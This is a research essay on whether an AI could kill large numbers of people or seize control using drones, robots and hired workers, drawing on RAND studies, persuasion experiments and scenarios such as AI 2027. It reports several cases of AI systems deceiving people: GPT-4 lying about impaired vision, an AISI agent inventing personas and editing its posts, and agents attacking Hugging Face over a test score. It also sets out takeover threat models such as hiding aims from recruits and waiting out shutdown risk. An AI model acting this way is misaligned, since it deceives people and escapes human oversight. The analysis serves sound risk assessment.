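The easiest way for an AI to get physical work done is probably to pay for it. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people by skill and location, give them tasks and pay them in cryptocurrency, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Typical jobs include making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

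Rentahuman has had far more publicity than business. The site claimed more than 70,000 registered workers, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles, according to Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*. Thirty people applied for a $40 job collecting a parcel, but nobody completed it. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing. The company itself says that customers now use the site to collect data for training robots and to run a laundromat that an AI manages.

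These problems are better evidence about one start-up than about whether an AI can hire people. An agent with money could use an ordinary freelance site and never mention that it was an AI. In a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4 told a freelance worker that it had impaired vision to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. Researchers helped it with parts of the task, and current agents would need less help.

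The people an AI hired would not have to share its aims, or even know them. Russian lorry drivers who carried Ukraine's drones towards the air bases in June 2025 reportedly thought they were delivering wooden cabins. Most of the work behind a conventional attack is similarly ordinary, and people do such work every day without asking what it is for. But concealment gets harder as the workforce grows, because suppliers, tax offices and customs officers all keep records. Concealment also fails once the attack begins, because the people who repair the machines then learn what the machines are used for.

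### How persuasive AI systems are

An AI might instead talk people into helping it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

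The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing, many returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
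| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. These results do not suggest the insight into human weakness that stories about superintelligence often assume.

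In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and people who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations. An AI that needed lasting loyalty would therefore have to keep talking to its recruits, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

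The British test of July 2026 is more worrying in one respect, because AISI had given the agent a security exercise and nobody had told it to persuade anyone. According to AISI's incident report, the agent researched the maintainers of a real software project, invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve its harmful code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer still refused to approve the code. AISI had deliberately switched off some safeguards, and it does not know whether the agent thought the exercise was fictional. But it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agent from succeeding.

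### How far this is from recruiting people into violence

None of these results comes close to showing that an AI could persuade someone to kill. Participants in the experiments risked at most a pound and had volunteered for a paid conversation with a stranger. The software maintainer only had to approve a change the agent had presented as harmless. A person asked to take part in an attack would risk prison or death, and would usually have weeks to think it over or tell someone.

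Average effects are also a poor guide here, because violent groups recruit from a very small minority. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot that had encouraged him. He had apparently been planning an attack before he began talking to the chatbot, so it did not recruit him, but the case shows that encouragement from software can matter to someone already close to violence.

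Human recruiters have persuaded people they met only online to commit serious crimes. In March 2024 several British men set fire to a London warehouse containing aid for Ukraine. Their ringleader had been in contact through Telegram with people linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization. An AI could send such messages as well as a person can. But nobody was hurt in the fire, and people willing to burn a warehouse are much easier to find than people willing to commit murder.

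Recruiting on a large scale would also expose the AI. Suppose one person in 1,000 agreed to help with a violent plan and one in 100 reported the approach to the police. To find 50 helpers, the AI would have to approach 50,000 people, and 500 of them would report it. Better targeting would improve these odds, but an AI would probably get much further by hiring people for innocent-looking work, without telling them about the violence, than by looking for willing killers.

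### What robots can do now

An AI would no longer depend on people for this work if there were enough robots able to do it. Factories use 5 million industrial robots and installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 59 per cent of them in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most of these are mechanical arms that repeat one task in one place. People install and repair them and supply them with parts, so a factory full of robots may need fewer workers but cannot run for long without any.

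Humanoid robots matter more for this purpose because in principle they could use tools, stairs and vehicles designed for people. Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The research firm Counterpoint counted just over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from another firm, Smart Analytics Global, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The counts may differ partly because sources disagree on whether a robot with a human torso and wheels is a humanoid.

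Few of these robots do industrial work. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports Counterpoint's finding that 33.6 per cent went into entertainment and 27 per cent into research and data collection, compared with 12.8 per cent into manufacturing and 4.9 per cent into logistics. Manufacturing and logistics together received about 3,900 new robots worldwide. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* reports a much higher figure from Smart Analytics Global, more than 70 per cent for industrial and commercial uses combined. "Commercial" may well include robots that greet customers, and the same article says that the number doing economically valuable work is still fairly small.

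One of the better-documented trials took place at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Over 11 months, robots from the American company Figure loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of work, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*. A full-time employee would have worked more hours over the same period.

Tests of language models as robot controllers show quick progress in software and much less in physical skill. *Butter-Bench* (2025) had models direct a small wheeled robot through household errands, such as bringing someone the butter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot completed 95 per cent. No model detected that the person it was serving had moved. All of these models are now more than a year old.

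Anthropic has more recently tested Claude with a robot dog. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes the first round, in which eight employees with no robotics expertise worked in two teams. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other. Ilie, Freeman and Troy's *Project Fetch* (2026) describes a second round, in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, operated the robot without a human team. It finished four tasks in under 10 minutes. According to AI Beat's *project fetch phase two* (2026), those tasks had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361.

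Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026) notes, however, that the robot dog still failed to fetch the ball. Opus 4.7 connected to sensors and wrote control programs very quickly, but that work is close to the programming that language models already do well. Neither test measured anything like replacing a pump in a power station, which takes strength, dexterity and the ability to cope with problems such as a rusted bolt.

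### The dependence argument

These limits give an AI a reason not to destroy the society around it. The argument has four steps:

1. The AI's computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts.
2. People supply these, and robots cannot yet replace them.
3. An AI that killed most people, or wrecked the industries they run, would therefore soon stop working.
4. An AI that wants to persist should wait until robots can do the work.

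Turchin makes a version of this argument in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He adds that ordinary robot factories, unlike nanotechnology, would be visible, and other countries could attack them before they were finished. RAND researchers also list the ability to operate without human maintainers as one of four requirements for extinction.

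In Turchin's scenario for an AI without nanotechnology, the AI takes over one country by ruling through human puppets, builds an independent robot economy there, and then attacks everyone else. The robots would be conventional or nearly so, but the attack relies on biological and nuclear weapons as well as drones. He suggests that the robot economy might take about a year to build and would have to be nearly as large as the world economy.

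That seems far too fast. Chip factories are the main difficulty, as Turchin says, and a new one usually takes several years to build even with thousands of experienced workers. He also admits that so much industry would be difficult to hide. One reader of his essay replied that the AI would not need to hide anything, because companies would buy robots that could maintain their data centres and would help with whatever the robots could not yet do. People would then gradually lose influence as the robot economy outgrew the human one. This is more plausible than a secret underground economy, and more troubling, because the preparations would look like ordinary business.

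An AI's dependence on people and industry is a much stronger reason to doubt that it would cause extinction than to doubt that it would cause mass casualties. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people, but American industry expanded throughout it. An AI could kill many thousands of people in one region without endangering its own power supply in another, particularly if it left power stations and chip factories alone. This dependence also does little to prevent a loss of human control, since an AI that ruled people could keep them working.

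### Replies to the argument

The AI might not care whether it survives. Most goals give an AI some reason to stay in operation, but a goal it could complete in an afternoon gives it little reason to secure spare parts for the following year. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a test score. An AI with such short-term aims might cause a disaster without planning for what came afterwards, but it would also have less reason to kill large numbers of people.

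Even an AI that was willing to die would have to keep running until it had finished, and a search for the last survivors could take months or years. An AI's indifference to its own survival therefore makes mass casualties somewhat more likely, but it does not remove this obstacle to extinction. A self-spreading biological weapon might remove it, which is one reason so many extinction scenarios depend on one.

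The second reply is that the AI could keep people working under its rule. Turchin accepts that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people, and one of his readers points out that police officers already arrest people because a computer shows a warrant. Forced labour has many precedents. By 1944 Germany had more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war working in its economy, most of them against their will. But the Nazis had guards to watch these workers, so an AI would need either loyal police or machines that could do the same job.

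This is the best reply, but it describes a loss of human control with most people still alive. Workers whom the AI could not replace would also keep some power over it, since they could strike or sabotage its equipment. That power would shrink as robots improved, so a population that survived the takeover could become dispensable a decade later.

A third reply is that the AI could use equipment that already exists. In the simplest version of this argument, the AI would need only a few computers, some solar panels and one or two robots capable of building more robots from salvaged parts. Solar panels last for 25 years or more, and abandoned cities would contain enormous numbers of chips. Sceptics answer that most power grids would fail within days or weeks without staff, and that each generation of robots made from scrap would probably be less precise than the last.

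Much depends on how much computing power the AI needs. A server with eight top-end AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, while the solar panels on an ordinary roof produce less than one on average. A dozen or more roofs, with batteries, might run one server, enough for a small number of copies of a present-day model. A large data centre uses tens of thousands of times as much power. Electricity would therefore not stop a very small remnant of the AI from surviving, but today's robots could not rebuild an industry for it. The reply would become much stronger if robots learned to do skilled repairs, even if few had been built.

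Waiting might also be too risky for the AI. Developers release new models every few months and eventually retire the old ones, so a misaligned AI that expected to be replaced might take the risk of acting early. Rival AI systems could add to the pressure. But if the AI acted before it could maintain itself, it would need to keep enough people alive and working, so an early attempt would more likely aim to control people than to exterminate them.

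Finally, the dependence argument is almost irrelevant to human misuse of AI, including a coup in which machines replace soldiers. A government that uses AI-controlled drones against a minority or a neighbouring country still has its own workers, factories and power stations. Hardly any human attacker would want to destroy the economy their own side depends on, and one who did would face the same labour shortage as an AI.

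### How fast robot production could grow

How long a patient AI would have to wait depends partly on how fast manufacturers can build robots. Market forecasts assume ordinary buyers. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Davidson and Hadshar, makes the more radical assumption that AI has already taken over all the thinking involved in production.

| Estimate | Growth | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
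| International Federation of Robotics, industrial robots | From 655,000 a year in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029 (about 7 per cent a year) | Demand continues its long-term trend |
| Smart Analytics Global, humanoid robots | From 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030 (about 70 per cent a year) | Customers find enough useful work for them |
| Davidson and Hadshar, robots and the factories that make them | Doubling about once a year | AI does all cognitive work, using current physical technology |

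Forecasts for humanoids have tended to rise. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 shipment estimate for China from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026). Manufacturers' targets deserve more caution. Tesla aims to make a million humanoids a year, but it accounted for slightly under 5 per cent, or fewer than 800, of the 16,000 installed worldwide in 2025, according to Counterpoint figures in Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*.

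If the Smart Analytics forecast is right, manufacturers will have shipped a little over a million humanoids by the end of 2030. If the number of robots then doubled every year, it would take nearly 12 more years to match the world's workers, of whom there are about 3.6 billion, one for one. An AI would need far fewer robots than that, because robots can work at night and much of the economy exists to feed, house and entertain people. Reaching 50 million robots at the same growth rate would take between five and six years. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the minimum an AI would need, and all of these figures assume that the robots can do the work.

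Annual doubling is fast but has happened before. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, equivalent to doubling every year. The government paid for almost everything and could move millions of people into the factories. For Davidson and Hadshar's estimate to hold, robots would have to do that physical work, and supplies of chips, motors and magnets would have to grow at the same rate.

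To judge when an AI could do without people, governments could ask the owners of large data centres, power stations and chip factories how long each site could operate with nobody there. Robot sales figures alone would not show this, since a million entertainment robots would not help an AI keep a power station running. If the owners' answers went from days to months, a misaligned AI would be losing its main reason to wait.

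## How many people could be killed: scenarios and estimates

There seems to be no careful published estimate of how many people an AI could kill using only conventional technology. The nearest substitutes are the historical record of killing with ordinary weapons, a rough model of the cost of using drones, a RAND study of extinction by other means, and several AI takeover scenarios.

### What people have done with conventional weapons

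| Event | Deaths | Time | People it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firebombing of Tokyo, March 1945 | About 100,000 | One night | About 3,000 airmen over the city, and many more on the ground |
| Allied bombing of Germany, 1940–45 | At least 305,000 civilians | Five years | Up to 1.3 million in the British and American combat commands |
| Siege of Leningrad, 1941–44 | Roughly 800,000 civilians, mostly from hunger | Nearly two and a half years | Hundreds of thousands of soldiers |
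| Massacres of Jews in the occupied Soviet Union, 1941–44 | At least 1.5 million, mostly by shooting | Three years | About 3,000 men in special killing units, helped by far more police, soldiers and local auxiliaries |
| Rwandan genocide, 1994 | At least 500,000 | About 100 days | About 200,000 killers |

The figure for Germany comes from the US government's 1945 bombing survey, and many later estimates are higher. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated the number of killers in Rwanda at 175,000 to 210,000.

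All of these events far exceeded the threshold for mass casualties, but they took very different amounts of labour. The raid on Tokyo killed about 30 people for every airman over the city, while the average killer in Rwanda murdered two or three. Expensive machinery explains much of the difference. The bombers used against Tokyo cost about $3 billion to develop and build, more than the atomic bomb, and they needed airfields, fuel and large ground crews. An AI that could fly them would have replaced the 3,000 airmen but few other people. In Rwanda, people did nearly all the work by hand, so armed machines could in principle have replaced many more of the killers.

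Control over the victims mattered at least as much as the weapons. German units could shoot so many people because an army had conquered the territory. In Rwanda the organizers controlled the radio, the roadblocks and much of the local administration. Most of the dead in Leningrad starved because an army surrounded the city and kept food out. An AI that controlled a country's police or food supply would therefore need far simpler weapons than one attacking from outside.

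The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the world's population, many of them through hunger and disease, and it took tens of millions of soldiers six years. The world's population was still larger in 1950 than in 1939. Conventional weapons have killed millions of people in past wars, but they have never come close to causing human extinction.

### What it would cost to kill everyone with drones

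Turchin is one of the few writers who have asked whether small armed drones could kill everyone. His 2018 paper begins with a deliberately simple model. With an allowance for drones that fail, it is

cost = number of people × price per drone ÷ share of drones that succeed.

He assumed 10 billion people, the $30 price of a cheap camera drone at the time, and no failures:

10 billion × $30 = $300 billion.

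Turchin considered this sum unaffordable even for a superpower, because he thought one would spend at most about $100 billion on such a weapon. The sum also leaves out the cost of getting the drones to their victims, which he expected to exceed the cost of the drones themselves.

More realistic figures make the total much larger. The world has about 8.2 billion people, a basic FPV drone costs about $500, and perhaps 25 per cent reach their targets. The attacker would need

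8.2 billion ÷ 0.25 ≈ 33 billion drones,

which would cost about $16 trillion. That is about six times what all the world's governments spent on their armed forces in 2024. At 8 million drones a year, the capacity that Ukraine claims, production would take about 4,100 years. Even the smartphone industry, which makes about 1.2 billion phones a year, would need 27 years to produce that many devices.

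Production on this scale might make drones much cheaper. Turchin used a rule of thumb that making 1,000 times as many of something cuts its cost sevenfold. By that rule, increasing production from 8 million drones to 33 billion would cut the price from $500 to about $48, and the total cost to about $1.6 trillion. But the price of basic FPV drones has stayed at a few hundred dollars while Ukraine's output has grown enormously, probably because factories were already mass-producing most of the parts, so the rule may be too optimistic for drones. To stay within Turchin's limit of $100 billion with three quarters of the drones failing, each would have to cost about $3.

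Neither total is a realistic estimate of what extinction would require, because the model assumes that the last victim is as easy to find as the first. In practice, a growing share of the survivors would be people drones could not reach, such as those on the submarines and remote islands that Turchin lists as refuges. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows that present drone production is too small by a factor of thousands, so an AI could not cause extinction simply by seizing existing drones.

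### Turchin's conditions, eight years later

Turchin concluded that autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk under four conditions:

1. Human-level AI arrives late compared with narrower AI and manufacturing.
2. Drones become extremely cheap, with prices below $1.
3. Defences against drones develop more slowly than the drones do.
4. Armies come to treat drone swarms as a strategic weapon for attacking civilians.

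He wanted the delay in human-level AI because he thought a superintelligence would make drone swarms irrelevant if it came first. His scenario required several years in which small, cheap drones could find people by themselves but no AI was much cleverer than people. Part of this has happened, since manufacturers now sell cheap guidance modules. But general-purpose AI has also advanced very quickly, so the period he had in mind may be short.

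A short period would not necessarily make the drones less dangerous. Turchin also suggests that a "young" AI, only somewhat more capable than people, might have no time to invent weapons and would take over existing military machines instead. He adds that a standing robot army lowers the intelligence needed to cause a catastrophe, because even a fairly simple malicious program could turn it against everyone. This is perhaps the most useful idea in the paper, since it does not require anyone to set out to build a doomsday weapon.

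The price has barely moved towards his condition, since even a basic FPV drone costs hundreds of times as much.

Defences against large long-range drones have improved, but jamming no longer works against many small drones. The third condition is therefore probably closer to being true for small drones and further from being true for large ones.

Military attitudes to small drones have changed the most. In 2018 only a few armed groups and armies used them as weapons. Whole armies now depend on them, though mainly to fight other soldiers. A war between great powers could lead armies to use them against civilians too, which is why Turchin thought such a war the most likely setting.

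He put the chance that drone swarms would cause extinction at about 1 per cent, a judgement that doesn't follow from the cost model. He thought it much more likely that drones would contribute to a wider catastrophe, for example in a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons. Drones might kill people the other weapons had missed, or push an already damaged society into collapse. He noted that even if drones killed nine tenths of humanity, the rest could still recover.

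### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, one of the most systematic attempts to work out whether an AI could kill everyone. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They also excluded any disaster that left enough survivors to rebuild, which might be only a few thousand people.

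They examined three existing threats that an AI might exploit:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world.
- **Pathogens.** They could not rule out extinction, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Climate change.** Faster warming of the ordinary kind would leave some places habitable, but deliberately producing huge quantities of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

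The climate case came closest to disproving the hypothesis. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers accepted that climate change was "a true extinction threat" but were unclear how an AI would play a key part in causing it. They did not think any of the three cases could lead to extinction by accident.

In every case an AI would need four things:

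1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. the ability to connect with and control the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they would help it and not discover the plan
4. the ability to survive and keep operating without human maintainers

RAND concluded that an AI would fail unless it met all four requirements. Three of them would apply almost unchanged to conventional technology. Of these, the ability to operate without people is the furthest from being met, for the reasons given in the previous section, while progress in hacking and persuasion has been much faster. The remaining requirement, the objective, is different because an AI that wanted control, or a high score on a test, might kill many people without having that objective.

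The study did not separately assess conventional weapons such as drone fleets, hacked vehicles or robot armies. Drones appear only in a supporting role in the pathogen case. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether such weapons could cause extinction.

Some of its reasoning still applies. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and so would a drone campaign that killed the same share. If every nuclear warhead in the world would not be enough to kill everyone, conventional bombs certainly would not be. Drones differ slightly from warheads because they could search for survivors, though a worldwide search would need working industry to support it. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, likewise says that any weapon would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment, to cause extinction.

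The RAND researchers acknowledge that an attacker might combine several methods. Conventional weapons that could not cause extinction by themselves might still contribute to it by killing the survivors of a deadlier attack, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The study's recommendations include fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring of disease. These measures would be worthwhile anyway, but they would not reduce the danger from drones or robots.

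### Taking control might require far fewer deaths

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risks, replied that RAND had set the wrong test. It argued that an AI would not be limited to the three methods in the study, and that people who seize power usually kill only enough people to convince the rest that resistance is hopeless. It added that an AI already in control could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

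The Observatory's example is the German invasion of the Netherlands in May 1940. The bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with about 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. That is

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013 per cent of the population.

The same share of today's world population would be about a million people. That would be an immense number of deaths, but a tiny fraction of what extinction would require.

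The example makes the bombing look more decisive than it was. German troops had already broken through the main Dutch defensive line and reached Rotterdam, and about 2,300 Dutch soldiers died in the campaign. Germany also threatened to bomb Utrecht. The Dutch commander surrendered because he could neither protect the cities nor stop the invading army. The government escaped to London and continued the war from there.

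No fixed percentage of deaths makes a country surrender. German bombing killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain between September 1940 and May 1941, roughly 0.09 per cent of the population and about seven times the Dutch proportion. Britain did not surrender, largely because the German army could not cross the Channel. Bombing has often failed to make a country surrender when no army was in a position to occupy it.

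An AI would need a substitute for that army, such as soldiers and police who obeyed it, enough armed machines, or the ability to cut off food and electricity indefinitely. A fleet of drones that could kill a million people but could not guard a building would not be enough by itself. People threatened by an AI could also destroy the computers it depends on, an option the Dutch did not have against their enemy in 1940.

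The occupation supports the Observatory's argument better than the surrender does. The Germans took control of the country with comparatively little violence, and that control then allowed them to kill on a much larger scale. Dutch officials, police and railway workers mostly kept doing their jobs. With their help, the Germans deported about 107,000 Jews, of whom about 102,000 died, almost 90 times as many people as the bombing of Rotterdam killed.

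Even so, the occupation lasted only five years, because foreign armies ended it. If humans lost control worldwide, nobody outside would be left to intervene, so the Observatory is right to treat such a loss as a catastrophe even if few people died. But an AI in control would still need a motive to cause extinction, and one that needed people's labour would have a reason to spare them.

### Published takeover scenarios

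Several writers have described AI takeovers in enough detail to specify which weapons kill people. One of the best known scenarios is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It has two endings, one in which developers continue to race and one in which they slow down. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI tell a different story to illustrate how a superintelligence might win.

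| Scenario | What does the killing | Part played by drones and robots | What needs new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Biological weapons kill almost everyone | Robots replace human industry; drones kill the survivors | The AI, the biological weapons and much better robots |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | An engineered disease at first, then whatever the AI invents | Robots take over the work of people who have died | The AI, the disease, capable robots and the later inventions |
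| Turchin's scenario without nanotechnology | Biological and nuclear weapons, together with drones | Robots run one country's economy; drones join the attack | Robots that can maintain an economy, and probably the biological weapons |
| *Stuxnet, not Skynet* | A mixture of drones, cyberweapons, biological weapons and robots | Countries adopt robots in their economies and armies | Robots that can run an economy |
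| *AI-Enabled Coups* | Possibly very little | Machines replace soldiers and police | Reliable military AI, and robots that can hold a capital |

The first four scenarios can end in extinction, but all of them use biological weapons, so none supports the claim that conventional technology would be enough for extinction. In *AI 2027* and in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, disease causes most of the early deaths. Drones appear in *AI 2027* only after biological weapons have left a few people alive in places such as bunkers and submarines. Using disease first makes sense militarily because it can spread without a factory producing a weapon for each victim.

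All four also rely on robots that do not exist yet. By the end of 2028, the robot economy in *AI 2027* produces a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. That is 24 times the number of humanoids that Smart Analytics Global expects manufacturers to ship in 2030. The figures are not directly comparable, because the scenario counts robots of every kind and has a superintelligence directing the factories. But the difference shows how much industry would have to grow in the scenario before the AI could do without people.

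*AI 2027* is more useful as an account of how people might lose control. In the race ending, an AI called Agent-5 advises politicians and generals, does them favours and warns the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons. The generals then set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say the story would still work if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist.

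People could lose control of their future to AI without anyone dying at the time. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which December 2027 is probably the last month when people have a plausible chance of keeping control. Agent-5, the AI in the scenario, could have attempted a coup that year but thought it too risky, because people might still have managed to switch it off. For the next two and a half years, most people are richer and healthier than before. The AI then kills them in mid-2030.

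By late 2029, everyone in the story knows that the AI's machines could overpower humanity. The AI might not need biological weapons by then, since a slower campaign with robots and drones could presumably achieve the same result. But that campaign would rely on robots that a superintelligence had designed and built in enormous numbers, and on new weapons such as insect-sized drones, which an AI limited to today's machines would not have.

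The summary of *AI 2027* also describes a slower ending, in which developers make an AI that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. This gives the committee power over the fate of humanity. The committee happens to use that power fairly well, but humanity would still have lost control if nobody could remove the committee.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that killing everyone with disease would be far less certain than the scenario suggests. He objects that only the attacker in the scenario seems to benefit from superhuman technology. If people also had advanced AI, they could use it to strengthen their defences. He therefore wants individuals to have AI systems that run on their own computers and are loyal to them.

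In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Some academics or small companies might eventually work it out, but by then it would be too late, and the leading AI could sabotage their efforts. His co-author Eli Lifland thought it mattered more whether people in 2028 could tell if an AI was trustworthy. Their reply is reasonable if every capable AI is misaligned in the same way, but that is a strong assumption when several companies build leading models.

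If Buterin is right about disease, causing extinction would be harder and conventional weapons would matter more, because drones and robots would have to kill far more than a few survivors. The scenario might then end with most people alive but powerless. His criticism gives little reason to think loss of control is less likely, since people in the scenario lose control long before anyone uses a biological weapon.

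### Scenarios with hijacked robots

Two other RAND publications deal more directly with conventional technology than the extinction study does. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) considers what could happen if someone took control of large numbers of civilian robots, vehicles and drones. It describes the worst that different attackers might do but doesn't estimate the number of deaths. An individual might cause one mass-casualty event, an organized group might cause several, and a hostile state might wage general war. The paper also mentions that a misaligned AI could coordinate large-scale attacks.

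The paper doesn't estimate how likely these possible effects are. Its worst cases assume an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and robots that are mobile, dexterous and widespread. Existing robots mostly lack that mobility and dexterity. The paper leaves out robot forces that states build for their own wars, so it doesn't cover an AI gaining control of an army's drones.

Among other measures, Vermeer and colleagues suggest encouraging manufacturers to make specialized robots, because a hijacked machine that can only vacuum floors or move boxes gives an attacker fewer options than one that can do almost anything. This would be useful even if the worst cases never became possible. However, specialized robots are also less useful to their owners, and the researchers admit that few restrictions on what robots can do would avoid economic harm.

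*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that tested how people might respond to such an attack. Participants played senior officials advising an American president. They first learned of a massive cyberattack by an unknown enemy. About a week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and had spread through digital systems worldwide. The agents controlled robots, drones, and water and power supplies.

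Participants disagreed about what to do, mainly because the right response depended on who was attacking. Measures that might deter China would be useless against an AI with no known motive. Many thought the government's present capabilities were insufficient and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. They wanted backup communications and infrastructure, faster ways to analyse hostile AI systems, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

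The exercises are fairly good evidence that the American government is unprepared. Their designers assumed from the start that an AI could do what the scenario described, so the exercises are not evidence that one could. They also didn't produce an estimate of how many people would die.

### What forecasts and official assessments leave out

Forecasts of AI catastrophe seldom distinguish between weapons. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that some estimates of the probability of "doom" cover only extinction while others include the collapse of civilization. Vermeer reports that forecasters often give AI a 0 to 10 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, but he doubts such numbers are much use for policy.

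In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and successful forecasters for separate estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI and of an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI expert gave the catastrophe a 12 per cent chance by 2100 and extinction 3 per cent. The median successful forecaster gave about 2 per cent and 0.4 per cent. These forecasts are now four years old, and they do not cover attacks that kill thousands or even millions, since even the lesser outcome means more than 800 million deaths, over ten times the toll of the Second World War.

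Official assessments have a similar gap. The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, criminal uses of AI-generated content and possible loss of control. It has no chapter on harm from drones or other conventional weapons. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four specific risks for developers to assess: nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In the United States, RAND (2024) assessed six global hazards for the government, including AI and nuclear war but not conventional war.

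AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for, follow much the same pattern. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its definition of severe harm includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people, close to the threshold for mass casualties used here, but none of its tracked categories covers conventional weapons. The frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research and, in Google DeepMind's case, manipulation and misalignment.

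AI companies' tests for hacking cover part of the problem, since an AI would need that skill to seize power stations or vehicles. Companies also restrict how customers may use their models. OpenAI's usage policy, for instance, prohibits using its services to develop, buy or use weapons, including conventional ones. But these rules do not show what a model could do if someone ignored them, or if the model acted without being asked.

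There are sensible reasons for these priorities. A chatbot does little to help a terrorist use a rifle, but it might give someone trying to make biological weapons the expertise they lack. Armies, not AI companies, own most of the dangerous conventional machines. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, a scholarly chapter on catastrophic risk, similarly calls for more attention to cases that involve both AI and weapons as destructive as nuclear ones.

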